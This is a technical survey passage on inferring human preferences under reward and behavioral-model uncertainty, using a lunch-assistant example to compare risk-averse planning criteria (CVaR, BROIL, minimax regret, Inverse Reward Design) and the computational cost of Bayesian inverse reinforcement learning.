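The assistant mostly asks about advance orders, where the answer would also reveal the most about the person's taste. It rarely asks about orders made on the spot, because all three remaining models predict pastry. If the person prefers salad but gives in to temptation, the assistant confidently orders pastry, which they would have chosen, even though they want salad.

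Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model is kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. For the tempted salad-lover, w is 0.1, which gives a probability of at least 0.9. The chance that the imitator asks for help shrinks toward zero over time. While the true model is kept, any event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the bound on its probability under the imitator falls slowly as the event becomes rarer. The result doesn't require the environment to reset, so it covers settings where a serious mistake would be permanent.

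The guarantee about questions is weak because it limits only the expected sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. The imitator may never stop asking, though it asks less and less often. The limit also grows with 1/α³. In a toy example about restaurant recommendations, with about half a million models and α = 10⁻¹⁴, it is more than 10⁴². In simulation, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and none of the fussy clients quit. The proofs also require the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. This requirement is easier to meet than in IRL because a model only has to predict behavior, so the same model can cover someone who thinks the salad bar is closed and someone who loves pastry, if they behave the same way.

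### Why does the bias carry over?

A better algorithm for matching the demonstrator would not remove the tempted person's bias, because guaranteeing to do at least as well as the demonstrator under every possible reward requires copying that bias. Suppose one possible reward favors pastry and another favors salad, and the tempted person orders pastry at 80% of on-the-spot lunches. An assistant that orders pastry more often does worse than the person under the reward that favors salad, and one that orders it less often does worse under the reward that favors pastry. The assistant therefore has to copy the 80% to do at least as well under both.

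Even informative advance orders may not change this. With correctly declared levels, they narrowed x to between −1 and 0.11, which rules out all but a slight preference for pastry. Because that slight preference is still possible, an assistant that must never do worse than the demonstrator still orders pastry 80% of the time, and the salad-lover still loses 0.8 per lunch. If the assistant compared itself with the best possible policy instead, it would order pastry only 10% of the time and lose at most 0.1 under any reward in the set.

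## How should a system act on the reward uncertainty that remains?

Suppose the lunch assistant also has to stock a small fridge the evening before. It can buy pastry, salad or some of each, and the value of each option depends on what the person really likes.

| Stock | If the person likes pastry | If the person likes salad |
|---|---|---|
| Pastry | 10 | −20 |
| Both | 6 | 4 |
| Salad | 0 | 10 |

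The loss of 20 applies when the assistant leaves only pastry for someone who would rather eat salad. After the person has chosen pastry on the spot three times, joint inference gives a probability of 0.88 that they like pastry. The assistant has to decide how to act given the remaining 0.12 probability that they don't.

### Why does expected reward ignore the spread?

The usual rule is to pick the policy with the highest expected reward. Let V(π, R) be the total reward that policy π earns under reward function R. As with the centroid of a feasible reward set, averaging over the posterior gives

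Σ P(R | D) V(π, R) = V(π, R̄), where R̄ = Σ P(R | D) R.

Maximizing expected reward is therefore the same as planning for one reward function, the posterior mean R̄. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point this out in *Inverse Reward Design* and object that such a planner ignores the uncertainty they had inferred. In the fridge example, the expected payoffs are 6.39 for pastry, 5.76 for both and 1.20 for salad, so the assistant stocks pastry. It would make the same choice if pastry were certain to be worth 6.39, with no chance of losing 20.

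If the payoffs measure everything that matters and the probabilities are right, no other choice does better on average than this one, and stocking both gives up 0.63 each time. Caution makes sense only if the payoffs understate some harms or the probabilities are wrong. The probabilities may well be wrong when they come from a posterior over what someone wants.

### Rules that give weight to the bad cases

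Let X be the payoff V(π, R) when R is drawn from the posterior. The table scores the three options under six rules.

| Rule | Score | Pastry | Both | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | mean of X | 6.39 | 5.76 | 1.20 |
| Variance penalty, c = 1 | mean of X − c × variance of X | −88.9 | 5.34 | −9.38 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | mean of X over the worst 20% of the posterior | −8.04 | 4.80 | 0 |
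| Worst case | min over R of V(π, R) | −20 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | max over R of [max over π′ of V(π′, R) − V(π, R)] | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| CVaR against a baseline π₀ | mean of V(π, R) − V(π₀, R) over its worst 20% | 0 | −4 | −10 |

The CVaR of stocking pastry is the average over the worst 20% of the posterior, which consists of the 12% in which the person likes salad and another 8% in which they like pastry. That average is (0.12 × −20 + 0.08 × 10)/0.2, or about −8. The baseline for the rule in the last row is to stock what the person has been choosing, which is pastry, so under that rule the system keeps stocking pastry. Under the other four cautious rules, it stocks both.

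A variance penalty penalizes payoffs above the mean as much as payoffs below it. Suppose the assistant could also leave the fridge empty, for a payoff of −5 whatever the person likes. With c = 100, stocking both scores −36.6 and the empty fridge scores −5, so the assistant leaves it empty, even though stocking both is better whichever taste the person has. An exponential rule, which maximizes −(1/k) ln(mean of exp(−kX)) for some positive k, never prefers an option that is worse in every case. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) uses this rule for agents that are unsure how their environment works. When k is small, the rule is nearly the mean minus k/2 times the variance, so the two rules differ much only when risk aversion is strong.

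### Caution depends on the doubt in the posterior

CVaR has a second definition that shows how much protection it can give. The average over the worst fraction a equals the lowest mean an adversary could produce by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/a. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses this definition for uncertain transitions, but it holds for any uncertain outcome. For the worst 20%, the adversary can make any reward function at most five times as likely. It can raise the 12% chance that the person likes salad to 60%, which is enough to make stocking pastry look terrible. If the posterior gives salad almost no probability, a fivefold increase is still too small to give much protection.

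| Posterior | P(likes salad) | CVaR of pastry | CVaR of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model alone, three pastries | 0.0014 | 9.79 | 5.99 |
| Joint inference, three pastries | 0.12 | −8.04 | 4.80 |
| Joint inference, five pastries from the person who thinks the salad bar is closed | 0.0017 | 9.75 | 5.98 |

An assistant with only the steady model stocks pastry even though it plans for the worst 20%. Its caution does not help a tempted salad-lover, because the assistant is already sure the person likes pastry. In the second row, joint inference leaves the assistant unsure about this. In the third row, the true explanation is not in the library, and the assistant again stocks pastry for someone who wants salad.

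For these payoffs, CVaR picks both only if the tail fraction a is below seven times P(likes salad). That limit is 84% after the three pastries and 1.2% for the person who thinks the salad bar is closed.

Under the worst-case and minimax-regret rules, the assistant stocks both in all three rows because these rules don't use the probabilities. It would also stock both for someone who had chosen pastry a thousand times, as long as it had not ruled salad out entirely.

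An intermediate approach applies CVaR to a set of distributions, such as a credal set, instead of a single distribution. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests this on an agent crossing a grid in which it knows most cells well but has observed one hazard cell only a few times. An agent that minimized risk under its best estimate still drove into the hazard while it had few observations of it. An agent with the same risk rule and a credal set took the longer, safe route throughout.

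The lunch assistant could do the same with the structured set of models, in which temptation can have any strength up to a limit. After three pastries, P(likes salad) can be as high as 0.41 under that set, so the assistant stocks both salad and pastry. After five, it can be at most 0.009, so the assistant stocks pastry. The set does not cover a false belief about the salad bar.

### Balancing the average and the worst cases

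Planning only for bad cases can make a system useless, as when a self-driving car never merges onto a busy road. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a method, BROIL, that combines the two aims:

maximize λ × (mean of X) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of X).

This objective is expected reward when λ = 1 and CVaR when λ = 0. X can be the policy's total reward or its advantage over the demonstrator.

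The policy that maximizes this objective is the solution to a linear program. The program describes a policy by the discounted time u(s, a) it spends on each state-action pair. As in Kim and colleagues' constraints, the total reward under each reward function sampled from the posterior is linear in these times, and further linear constraints keep u to what some policy could really produce. CVaR fits into the same program through a third formula,

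CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/a) × mean of max(σ − X, 0)],

which adds one unknown, σ, and one shortfall variable per sampled reward. At the best σ, a fraction a of the sampled rewards give a payoff of σ or less. Brown and colleagues solved a program with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop.

In the fridge example, using the worst 20%, BROIL stocks only pastry if λ is above 0.95 and both foods if λ is between 0.21 and 0.95. Below 0.21 it randomizes, stocking both with probability 5/6 and only salad otherwise. This gives an expected payoff of 5 whichever food the person likes, slightly better than the guaranteed 4 from always stocking both. Randomizing protects against a wrong guess about taste, but a pastry-lover still finds only salad one day in six on average.

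The first experiment in Brown and colleagues had no demonstrator. A factory had to decide when to replace parts in aging machines. Under the prior, leaving the parts in place usually cost little but occasionally cost a great deal, and this risk grew as the machines aged. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and used λ to weight average reward against reward in the worst 1% of cases. With λ = 1, which counts only the average, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0, which counts only the worst cases, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third of four stages and always in the last. Giving up a little average reward greatly improved reward in the worst cases.

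In the second experiment, a robot saw one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstration showed some preference for white but did not cover one corner of the grid, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. When the robot planned for the mean reward, it took the shortcut. When it planned for the worst 5% of reward measured relative to the demonstrator, it avoided red completely. But when it planned for the worst 5% of *total* reward, it also took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might have negative reward too, in which case a long detour is worse than one step on red. An agent can therefore be as cautious as possible about its total reward and still enter the cells it knows least about.

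Both versions of BROIL did better on average and in the tail than maximum entropy IRL and a linear-programming method related to Syed and Schapire's game. Brown and colleagues measured this on rewards drawn from the posterior, the same distribution BROIL optimizes over, so the result confirms that the optimization works but is not evidence that the posterior contains the right reward. They also state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

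### Scaling up to continuous control

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known transition function. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements with PG-BROIL, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps from trial runs. At each step it scores the same runs under every sampled reward function, then gives extra weight in the next update to the rewards under which the current policy does worst. A reward with probability p gets weight p × λ, plus p × (1 − λ)/a if it belongs to the worst fraction a. The scoring takes more computation than ordinary training but no extra trial runs.

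Javed and colleagues taught a simulated robot to collect trash and stay out of a gray border region, using three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. They also taught a robot arm to reach a target, using five comparisons in which the arm never entered a region of unknown value. In the test, that region was sometimes in the way.

| What the policy optimized | Trash collected | Steps in gray region | Arm: steps at target | Arm: steps in unknown region |
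|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Posterior mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Mean and CVaR (PG-BROIL) | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

In the trash task, caution made the robot more active. The demonstrators spent most of their time in the white region, so the mean reward gave about equal credit for being there and for collecting trash. A robot optimizing the mean reward could score well by just staying there. Many rewards in the posterior gave the white region a negative score, so the cautious robot collected trash instead.

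The arm's results varied widely between runs, and its advantage over the mean-reward policy in time spent at the target is too small to mean much. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL learned from three comparisons and scored 23.9, while none of five alternatives scored above 1.7. For the trash task and Boxing, though, Javed and colleagues report results for the best λ value they tried. Choosing that value required the true score, which an observer trying to infer what a person wants does not have.

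### What should a reward be compared with?

Inverse Reward Design treats a reward function written by an engineer as evidence about the true reward. The engineer had a particular training environment in mind, so the system takes the written reward as evidence only of what behavior is good in that environment. The method assumes that the probability of an engineer writing a given reward is proportional to exp(β × true reward of the training behavior it produces). If the training environment contained only grass and dirt, the written reward provides no evidence about lava, so true rewards that penalize lava are as likely as those that ignore it.

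The planner then samples reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. It can use a single worst reward for the whole route or a different worst reward at each step. The second option is more conservative, but it performed much better in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because the sample then needs only one bad reward for each type of terrain, rather than a single reward that is bad for all the relevant types.

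They warn that a cautious planner is sensitive to arbitrary *offsets*. Adding the same constant to every payoff under one reward function changes nobody's behavior, so no data can determine that constant, but it can change the planner's choice. Suppose we add 30 to all the payoffs in the salad column, making them 10 for pastry, 34 for both and 40 for salad. A salad-lover ranks the options as before, but their worst cases are now 10, 6 and 0, so the worst-case rule and CVaR stock pastry. Choices based on expected reward or minimax regret don't change, because a constant added to every option cancels when we compare them.

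A cautious planner therefore needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three: the starting state, the average features of the training behavior, and a measure of how much reward the environment offers overall. The training behavior worked best in their tests, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. The reference point determines what the system does when it is unsure. For example, if the starting state's reward is set to zero, a robot that does not know what is good tries to stay where it is.

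Measuring reward relative to the demonstrator, as one version of BROIL does, also cancels the offset. But it makes the demonstrator's behavior the safe default, even when that behavior results from temptation. With pastry as the baseline, stocking pastry has an advantage of zero under every reward, so every other option appears risky. If the canteen had always stocked both and the assistant used that as its baseline, the CVaR scores would be −12.8 for pastry, 0 for both and −6 for salad, and the assistant would keep stocking both.

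Planning for the worst case also requires a limit on the size of the rewards, and the demonstrations don't determine that limit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows with a small example that if the feasible rewards can be arbitrarily large, every policy's worst-case loss can be too. All policies are then equally bad by the worst-case criterion, so it can't be used to choose between them.

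Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this planner in grid experiments with one that took the written reward literally. The cautious planner usually avoided lava, even when its input described terrain only as 50 noisy numbers and the designer did not know about lava. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that had to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the planner had to reason about terrain that the classifier had already mislabeled.

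### Minimax regret with a demonstrator

*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) trains a policy to minimize its largest regret over a set of rewards, rather than using a posterior. The set contains every reward function that explains the demonstrations well enough to score at least a threshold δ on the usual IRL objective. The method trains a *protagonist*, the policy that the system will use, against an *antagonist*, a policy trained to maximize the current reward. It also searches the set for the reward under which the protagonist scores furthest below the antagonist.

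In one example, the true task is to visit each of two places at least half the time. The best-fitting reward gives credit for only one of them, so its optimal policy reaches the other less than a quarter of the time and fails. At a threshold of 2.8, only this reward qualifies. When Zhou and Li lowered the threshold to below 1.1, the policy with the smallest maximum regret divided its visits well enough to succeed.

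The method provably avoids failure under two main conditions. First, under each reward that matches the task, successful policies must earn similar amounts and failing ones clearly less. Second, some policy must do well under every reward in the set, which is impossible if the set contains a reward and its exact negative. In simulated mazes, the method learned from ten demonstrations and performed better than the alternatives when the test maze had extra walls. In one of the simulated walking tasks, it needed half as many training iterations.

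In the fridge example, the outcome depends on the threshold δ. Given eight pastries and two salads, a pastry-lover would have lost an average of 0.2 per lunch and a salad-lover 0.8. If δ is 0.5, only a taste for pastry stays in the set, and minimizing the largest regret means stocking pastry. The rule that ignores probabilities is then as wrong as the others, because the threshold excluded the true reward before planning began.

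### How many models of the person do these methods use?

Each of these methods hedges over rewards but interprets the evidence through a single model of the person.

| Method | Evidence | Assumed model of the person |
|---|---|---|
| BROIL | Demonstrations | Boltzmann-rational, β = 10 |
| PG-BROIL | Comparisons of demonstrations | One fixed model of how people compare them |
| Inverse Reward Design | A written reward function | A designer who is nearly optimal, with random errors |
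| PAGAR | Demonstrations | An optimal expert |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave designers with systematic biases to future work.

The planning step doesn't require a single behavioral model, because BROIL accepts any list of reward functions with probabilities. The lunch assistant can sample pairs of a taste and a behavioral model from its joint posterior, discard the models, and pass the tastes to BROIL. In the fridge example, this change to the input changes the choice under CVaR from pastry to both, with the same planner and tail fraction.

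### What does caution cost?

If the posterior is right, stocking both foods lowers the assistant's average payoff by 0.63 compared with stocking pastry, but a salad-lover gets 4 instead of −20. The loss is small because stocking both suits both tastes fairly well. If the fridge had room for only one food, an assistant using CVaR would choose salad even though the person probably prefers pastry, and the expected payoff would fall from 6.39 to 1.20.

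A cautious system also avoids good things it doesn't recognize. A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will avoid lava but also, in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a giant pot of gold.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) measured how much reward a cautious agent lost in 12-by-12 grids while it was still learning what its user wanted. It compared a variance penalty, with weight c = 1 or c = 100, with planning for the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards at each step. The penalty with c = 1 best balanced safety and reward. But while the agent was unsure, even this penalty made it take very safe routes that earned much less than planning for the mean reward would have. The more cautious settings sometimes kept the agent near its starting point, a failure Liampas calls *blindness to success*. The loss disappeared abruptly once the agent had almost identified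 the true reward.

No formula gives the right amount of caution. Javed and colleagues report λ values of 0.8 for collecting trash, 0.15 for the robot arm and 0.3 for Boxing, so a user can't assume that a setting that works in one task will work in another. They also found that training became unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2 on both average reward and CVaR, even though λ = 0 optimizes only CVaR. When Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested three risk-averse settings on financial options, the weakest produced an overly cautious policy, while the two stronger ones produced policies that behaved much like those from ordinary training. Noisy training may explain this, but a user still can't rely on a stronger setting to produce a more cautious policy.

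### When is it better to ask?

Asking the person what they like can let the assistant make the right choice instead of a compromise. If it could learn the person's taste for certain, it would always earn 10 instead of the 6.39 it now expects, so it should be willing to give up as much as 3.61 in reward for the answer. If people name their true favorite only 80% of the time, the answer "pastry" leads the assistant to stock pastry, and "salad" raises P(likes salad) to 0.35, which leads it to stock both. Asking then raises its expected payoff to 8.00, so even this unreliable answer is worth 1.61. When an expected-reward planner can ask, the spread of its posterior does matter, because the answer may change what it does.

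Liampas's agent acts cautiously until the user's answers to its questions make clear what the user wants. It gathers a batch of environments and shows the user several candidate reward functions. For each environment, the user picks the candidate that produces the best behavior. With ten environments per batch, one question, answered once for each environment, identified the true reward. An earlier method that asked about only one environment came close after about 50 questions but never fully identified it. When new kinds of terrain kept appearing, Liampas's agent needed about 40 answers. The paper is a single-author preprint, and a program that knew the true reward gave all the answers, simulating a nearly rational person. Liampas notes that real people would find the comparisons much harder.

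An overconfident assistant will calculate that it gains nothing by asking the person what they like. For the person who thinks the salad bar is closed, P(likes salad) is 0.0017. The 80%-reliable answer "salad" would raise it only to 0.007, but an expected-reward planner would change its decision only if the probability exceeded one in seven. The assistant would therefore stock pastry whatever the person said. A worst-case planner wouldn't gain from the question either, because the answer shifts the probabilities without ruling out either taste.

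If the library also includes a model in which the person believes the salad bar is closed, with a prior of 0.1, then P(likes salad) after the five pastries is 0.11. A system using CVaR then stocks both, and learning the person's taste for certain would be worth 3.3.

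## How much computation does hedging take?

The lunch assistant can do joint inference by hand because lunch requires no planning, and it can look up the probability of each choice in a table. When actions have later consequences, the assistant has to solve a planning problem for every pair of reward and behavioral model it considers, to work out what a person with that reward and model would do.

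### Counting the planning problems

Suppose a library has five models, each with one parameter that can take ten values, and the observer samples 1,000 reward functions. The observer must then solve 5 × 10 × 1,000 = 50,000 planning problems, compared with 1,000 for one fixed model. At 0.1 seconds each, the library takes about 83 minutes and the single model takes under two. The problems are independent, so many processors can share the work. Each solution is a whole policy, so further choices in the same environment require almost no extra computation.

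Some parameters require less computation than others. In the Boltzmann formula, Q\* doesn't depend on β, so solving one planning problem covers all ten values of β. If β were the parameter in one of the five models, the total would fall to 41,000. Changing the discount factor changes Q\*, so each value needs its own solution. The number of reward functions can also grow quickly. With ten values per reward parameter, three parameters give 1,000 reward functions and six give a million.

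Waiting 83 minutes for 50,000 planning problems is tolerable, but that figure assumes 0.1 seconds per problem, which may be far too optimistic. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) ran ordinary Bayesian IRL on a maze of doors, keys and gems with about 100,000 states. Preparing policies for three possible goals took 3,326 seconds, or about 18 minutes per goal. At that rate, 1,000 planning problems would take about 13 days on one machine, and 50,000 would take 21 months.

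### Which biases make each problem harder?

With an ordinary discount factor, a planner needs only one value for each state. Under hyperbolic discounting, the factor depends on how far the reward is from the moment of decision, so the planner needs a separate value for every state at every delay. If it looks 50 steps ahead, its table of values is up to 50 times as large.

Modeling false beliefs can take even more computation, because people correct them as they go. Someone planning a walk past a noodle shop may know that it is open, know that it is closed, or not know either way. With ten shops there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states of knowledge, and the planner may need a value for every location in each of them. The observer also has to consider different starting beliefs, which increases the number of pairs.

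### Why are the model weights hard to estimate?

After solving the planning problems, the observer must still compute each model's marginal likelihood, which is its fit to the data averaged over all rewards. In the lunch example, this is an average of two numbers. With continuous rewards, the obvious method is to draw rewards at random from the prior and average the probability of the data under each one.

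Suppose a reward has three parameters and explains the data only if each parameter falls in the right tenth of its range. On average, one draw in 1,000 will succeed, so there is a 37% chance that 1,000 draws all fail. If they do, the observer will give the model almost no weight, even if it is the true one. With ten parameters, one draw in ten billion will succeed on average.

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which move step by step toward rewards that fit the data well, can find the right region more easily. But the samples don't directly show how much of the prior that region occupies, which the marginal likelihood depends on. One solution is to let the sampler move between models as well as rewards, and to use the share of time it spends in each model as that model's weight. This works only if the sampler switches models often enough, which is difficult when each model requires a different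 reward to explain the data. For example, the steady model might fit only if the person prefers pastry, and the tempted model only if the person prefers salad.

### Planning only as far as the person has got

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduce the computation by assuming that people don't plan everything in advance. In their model, a person searches for a plan up to a random limit, follows the partial plan they find, and searches again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Their algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and the plan so far. After each observation, it extends only the plans that have run out and reweights the hypotheses by how well they predicted what happened. When too few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it drops the unlikely ones.

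The table compares SIPS with ordinary Bayesian IRL. The times are averages per observed step, including preparation. Accuracy is how often each method ranked the true goal highest, measured three-quarters of the way through an episode.

| Task | Goals | States | SIPS: seconds | IRL: seconds | SIPS: correct | IRL: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 2.55 | 0.16 | 67% | 92% |
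| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.86 | 154 | 74% | 33% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 4.15 | 63.6 | 91% | 56% |
| Detecting computer intrusions | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 28.0 | 1,069 | 87% | 5% |

In the doors and intrusion tasks, IRL did no better than guessing because its planner stopped before converging. In the taxi task, which is small enough to plan completely, IRL was faster and more accurate than SIPS. IRL does most of its computation in advance. Once its policies are ready in the doors task, it needs only 0.12 seconds per step, compared with 0.70 for SIPS, so its total time would be lower than that of SIPS after about 5,700 steps.

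Most of the savings seem to come from ignoring irrelevant states. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the IRL planner information that no real observer has, namely which states the person would visit, it was faster than SIPS in every task except Doors, Keys and Gems.

The comparison favors SIPS somewhat, because its own model of a person generated the non-optimal episodes. But in a small test on five people, it still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the doors task and 73% in the blocks task. A more serious limitation for a library of models is that the speed comes from one behavioral model, in which people plan a little at a time, and SIPS would not speed up inference in the same way for a model in which people work out a complete policy first. It also considers only a fixed list of goals.

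### Simulating only what fits the evidence

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses a related problem, inferring someone's goal from a single snapshot of their location. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and discarded those that did not pass through that location. It used more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal in a seven-by-seven grid.

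The new method starts from the observed place and simulates forward to the goal and backward to a possible starting point, so every simulated journey fits the snapshot. Going backward, it chooses more often the steps a rational person would most likely have taken, then reweights the result to correct for that bias. It stops at random and makes a similar correction for the journeys it cuts short. Chandra and colleagues borrowed these techniques from computer graphics, where programs trace light backward from the camera because most rays leaving a lamp never reach the camera.

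Chandra and colleagues report comparable results from ten samples per goal, a 30,000-fold reduction. This figure measures the number of samples, not running time, and ten samples are not always enough. In the simple grid, the inferred probabilities differed from a 1,000-sample estimate by an average total-variation distance of 0.03, but in a block-stacking task the distance was 0.36. Computation still grows in proportion to the number of goals, and the paper does not establish how fast the estimates converge, which it leaves to future work.

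They point out that because their estimate of the likelihood is right on average, even when it is noisy, a Markov chain could use it to sample goals instead of checking every one. The same approach could in principle help sample pairs of rewards and behavioral models.

### Considering fewer hypotheses

Considering only plausible goals also saves work. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) had observers guess which English word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. Depending on the blocks, there were 145 to 807 possible words. Exact inference takes work proportional to the product of the number of goals, the search budget at each step and the number of steps. With 800 words, a budget of 100 and ten steps, that is 800,000 units of search.

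Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version of SIPS uses a model of common letter sequences to suggest words that complete the partial word on the table. It then checks whether the person's moves make sense for each suggestion. If "ink" is on the table, "pink" is a natural guess, but it becomes unlikely if the person puts a T on top of the P. If the method proposes ten words at each step and keeps ten, the same task takes at most 64,000 units, most of them spent checking new suggestions against earlier moves. They report accuracy similar to that of exact inference, using between 2 and 50 samples.

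*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies the idea to robots that learn a task from one to three demonstrations. A model trained on images and text writes short programs describing what the demonstrator might be trying to do, and a planner scores them. Exact scoring would require solving too many long planning problems, so the method uses an approximation that runs on graphics processors. The robots' success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than with similar methods that didn't infer intent this way.

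Proposing rewards based on what the person has achieved could be risky when the person is biased. If someone has just taken three pastries, this method would suggest a taste for pastry and might never suggest one for salad. Leaving out hypotheses to save computation can therefore bring back the problem the library was meant to solve.

### Can the observer avoid planning altogether?

The observer doesn't need to do any planning to learn from comparisons between recorded clips under the usual model, in which the person tends to choose the clip with more total reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the observer calculates the feature totals for each clip once. Testing a new reward then takes one multiplication per feature and clip. With 100 features and five comparisons of two clips each, testing 50,000 rewards takes about 50 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in less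 than a second.

Javed and colleagues used this kind of inference on a trash-collecting task and the game Boxing, with two or three hand-chosen features per task. For images, an observer can train a neural network once to produce features and then infer only the weights on those features.

The method takes little computation because the model leaves out what happens after a clip ends. The observer would again have to solve a planning problem for every reward if it included people who also value the final state, like those Marklund and colleagues describe.

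A trained neural network can also replace the planner, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, which used 8,000 training examples. But if each of our five models needed that many, we would have to solve 40,000 problems, only 10,000 fewer than the number we wanted to avoid. Training the networks is worthwhile if the observer can reuse them for many people or environments. Any errors in a network also become errors in the likelihood.

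### Which cautious plans are hard to find?

Hedging over behavioral models adds computation to inference but need not add any to planning, because the planner still receives 1,000 rewards, only with different weights. How much computation planning takes then depends mostly on the criterion.

Maximizing expected reward requires solving one ordinary planning problem. Optimizing CVaR is a convex problem, which BROIL solves as a linear program when the states and sampled rewards are finite. The worst-case rule can also be solved with linear programs if linear constraints define the set of possible rewards. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) describes a method that starts with a few rewards, finds the best policy for them and adds the possible reward that hurts this policy most. It repeats these steps until no possible reward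 hurts the policy more than those already included.

**Minimax regret** is harder to compute. Regan and Boutilier credit Xu and Mannor (2009) with proving that it is NP-hard for such a set. A policy's regret is a convex function of the reward, so its maximum is at a corner of the set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain scores. The problem is easy for a short list of rewards, such as the two tastes in the fridge example, because the planner can find the best total for each one and then solve a single linear program.

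*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) proposed minimax regret for planning while a system is still asking people about their preferences. Their 2010 paper speeds up the calculation by using *nondominated* policies, which are best for at least one possible reward. The adversary needs to compare a policy only with these. In random problems with 64 states, finding them took about one second with two reward parameters, five seconds with four, 20 minutes with six and 22 hours with eight. The number of policies rose from about 2 to about 6,100. The number of states mattered much less. A small subset of the policies often gives a close approximation. Regan and Boutilier's later *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* adds and removes policies during questioning because the full set is usually too large.

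*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* gives an exact step-by-step method for cases where the uncertainties are independent. Uncertainties about taste usually aren't independent, because someone who likes salad on Monday probably likes it on Tuesday too.

**Percentile criteria**, also called value at risk, maximize the reward that a policy reaches in, say, 80% of cases. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) shows that some versions can be solved efficiently while others are intractable. For example, if the uncertain rewards are jointly normal, each policy's total reward is also normal. Its 20th percentile is the mean minus 0.84 standard deviations, and maximizing that is a convex problem. Javed and colleagues and *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019)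 both cite Delage and Mannor as showing that the general problem is NP-hard.

With a list of sampled rewards, the hard part is choosing which ones to ignore. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 rewards out of 100. CVaR avoids that choice, and is safer, because it counts the worst cases instead of ignoring them. In the fridge example, the 80% criterion scores stocking pastry at 10, stocking both at 6 and stocking salad at 0. It selects pastry because the 12% chance of losing 20 falls entirely within the fifth of cases it ignores.

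Ruling out randomized policies can also make an easy problem hard. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a model in which only a limited number of states can differ from their expected values. Earlier work had shown that if only rewards are uncertain, the best randomized policy can be computed efficiently. Wu and colleagues show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if just one final reward is uncertain.

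### Comparing the costs

The table lists some of the larger problems researchers have reported. These problems differ in difficulty, and the averaging example covers many goals under one behavioral model rather than a full library of models.

| Approach | What must be solved | How the cost grows | A large reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over models | One planning problem for each pair of a reward and a model setting | With the number of rewards times the number of model settings | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues: 20 goals, about 10³⁰ states |
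| Robust inference | One min-max problem, convex for linear objectives | With the number of records and variables; NP-hard for quadratic objectives | Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues: 50 decision variables |
| Feasible reward sets | A linear program | With states times actions, plus the number of demonstrators | Kim and colleagues: a 20-by-20 grid with 20 demonstrators |
| Risk-averse planning with CVaR | A linear program, or policy training that scores each run under every sampled reward | With states times actions and the number of sampled rewards; training avoids listing the states | Brown and colleagues: 3,600 states by linear program; Javed and colleagues: the video game Boxing by training |
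| Minimax regret over a continuous reward set | An NP-hard problem, or linear programs built from nondominated policies | With the number of nondominated policies, which rises steeply with the number of reward parameters | Regan and Boutilier: 64 states and eight reward parameters, 22 hours to find the policies |
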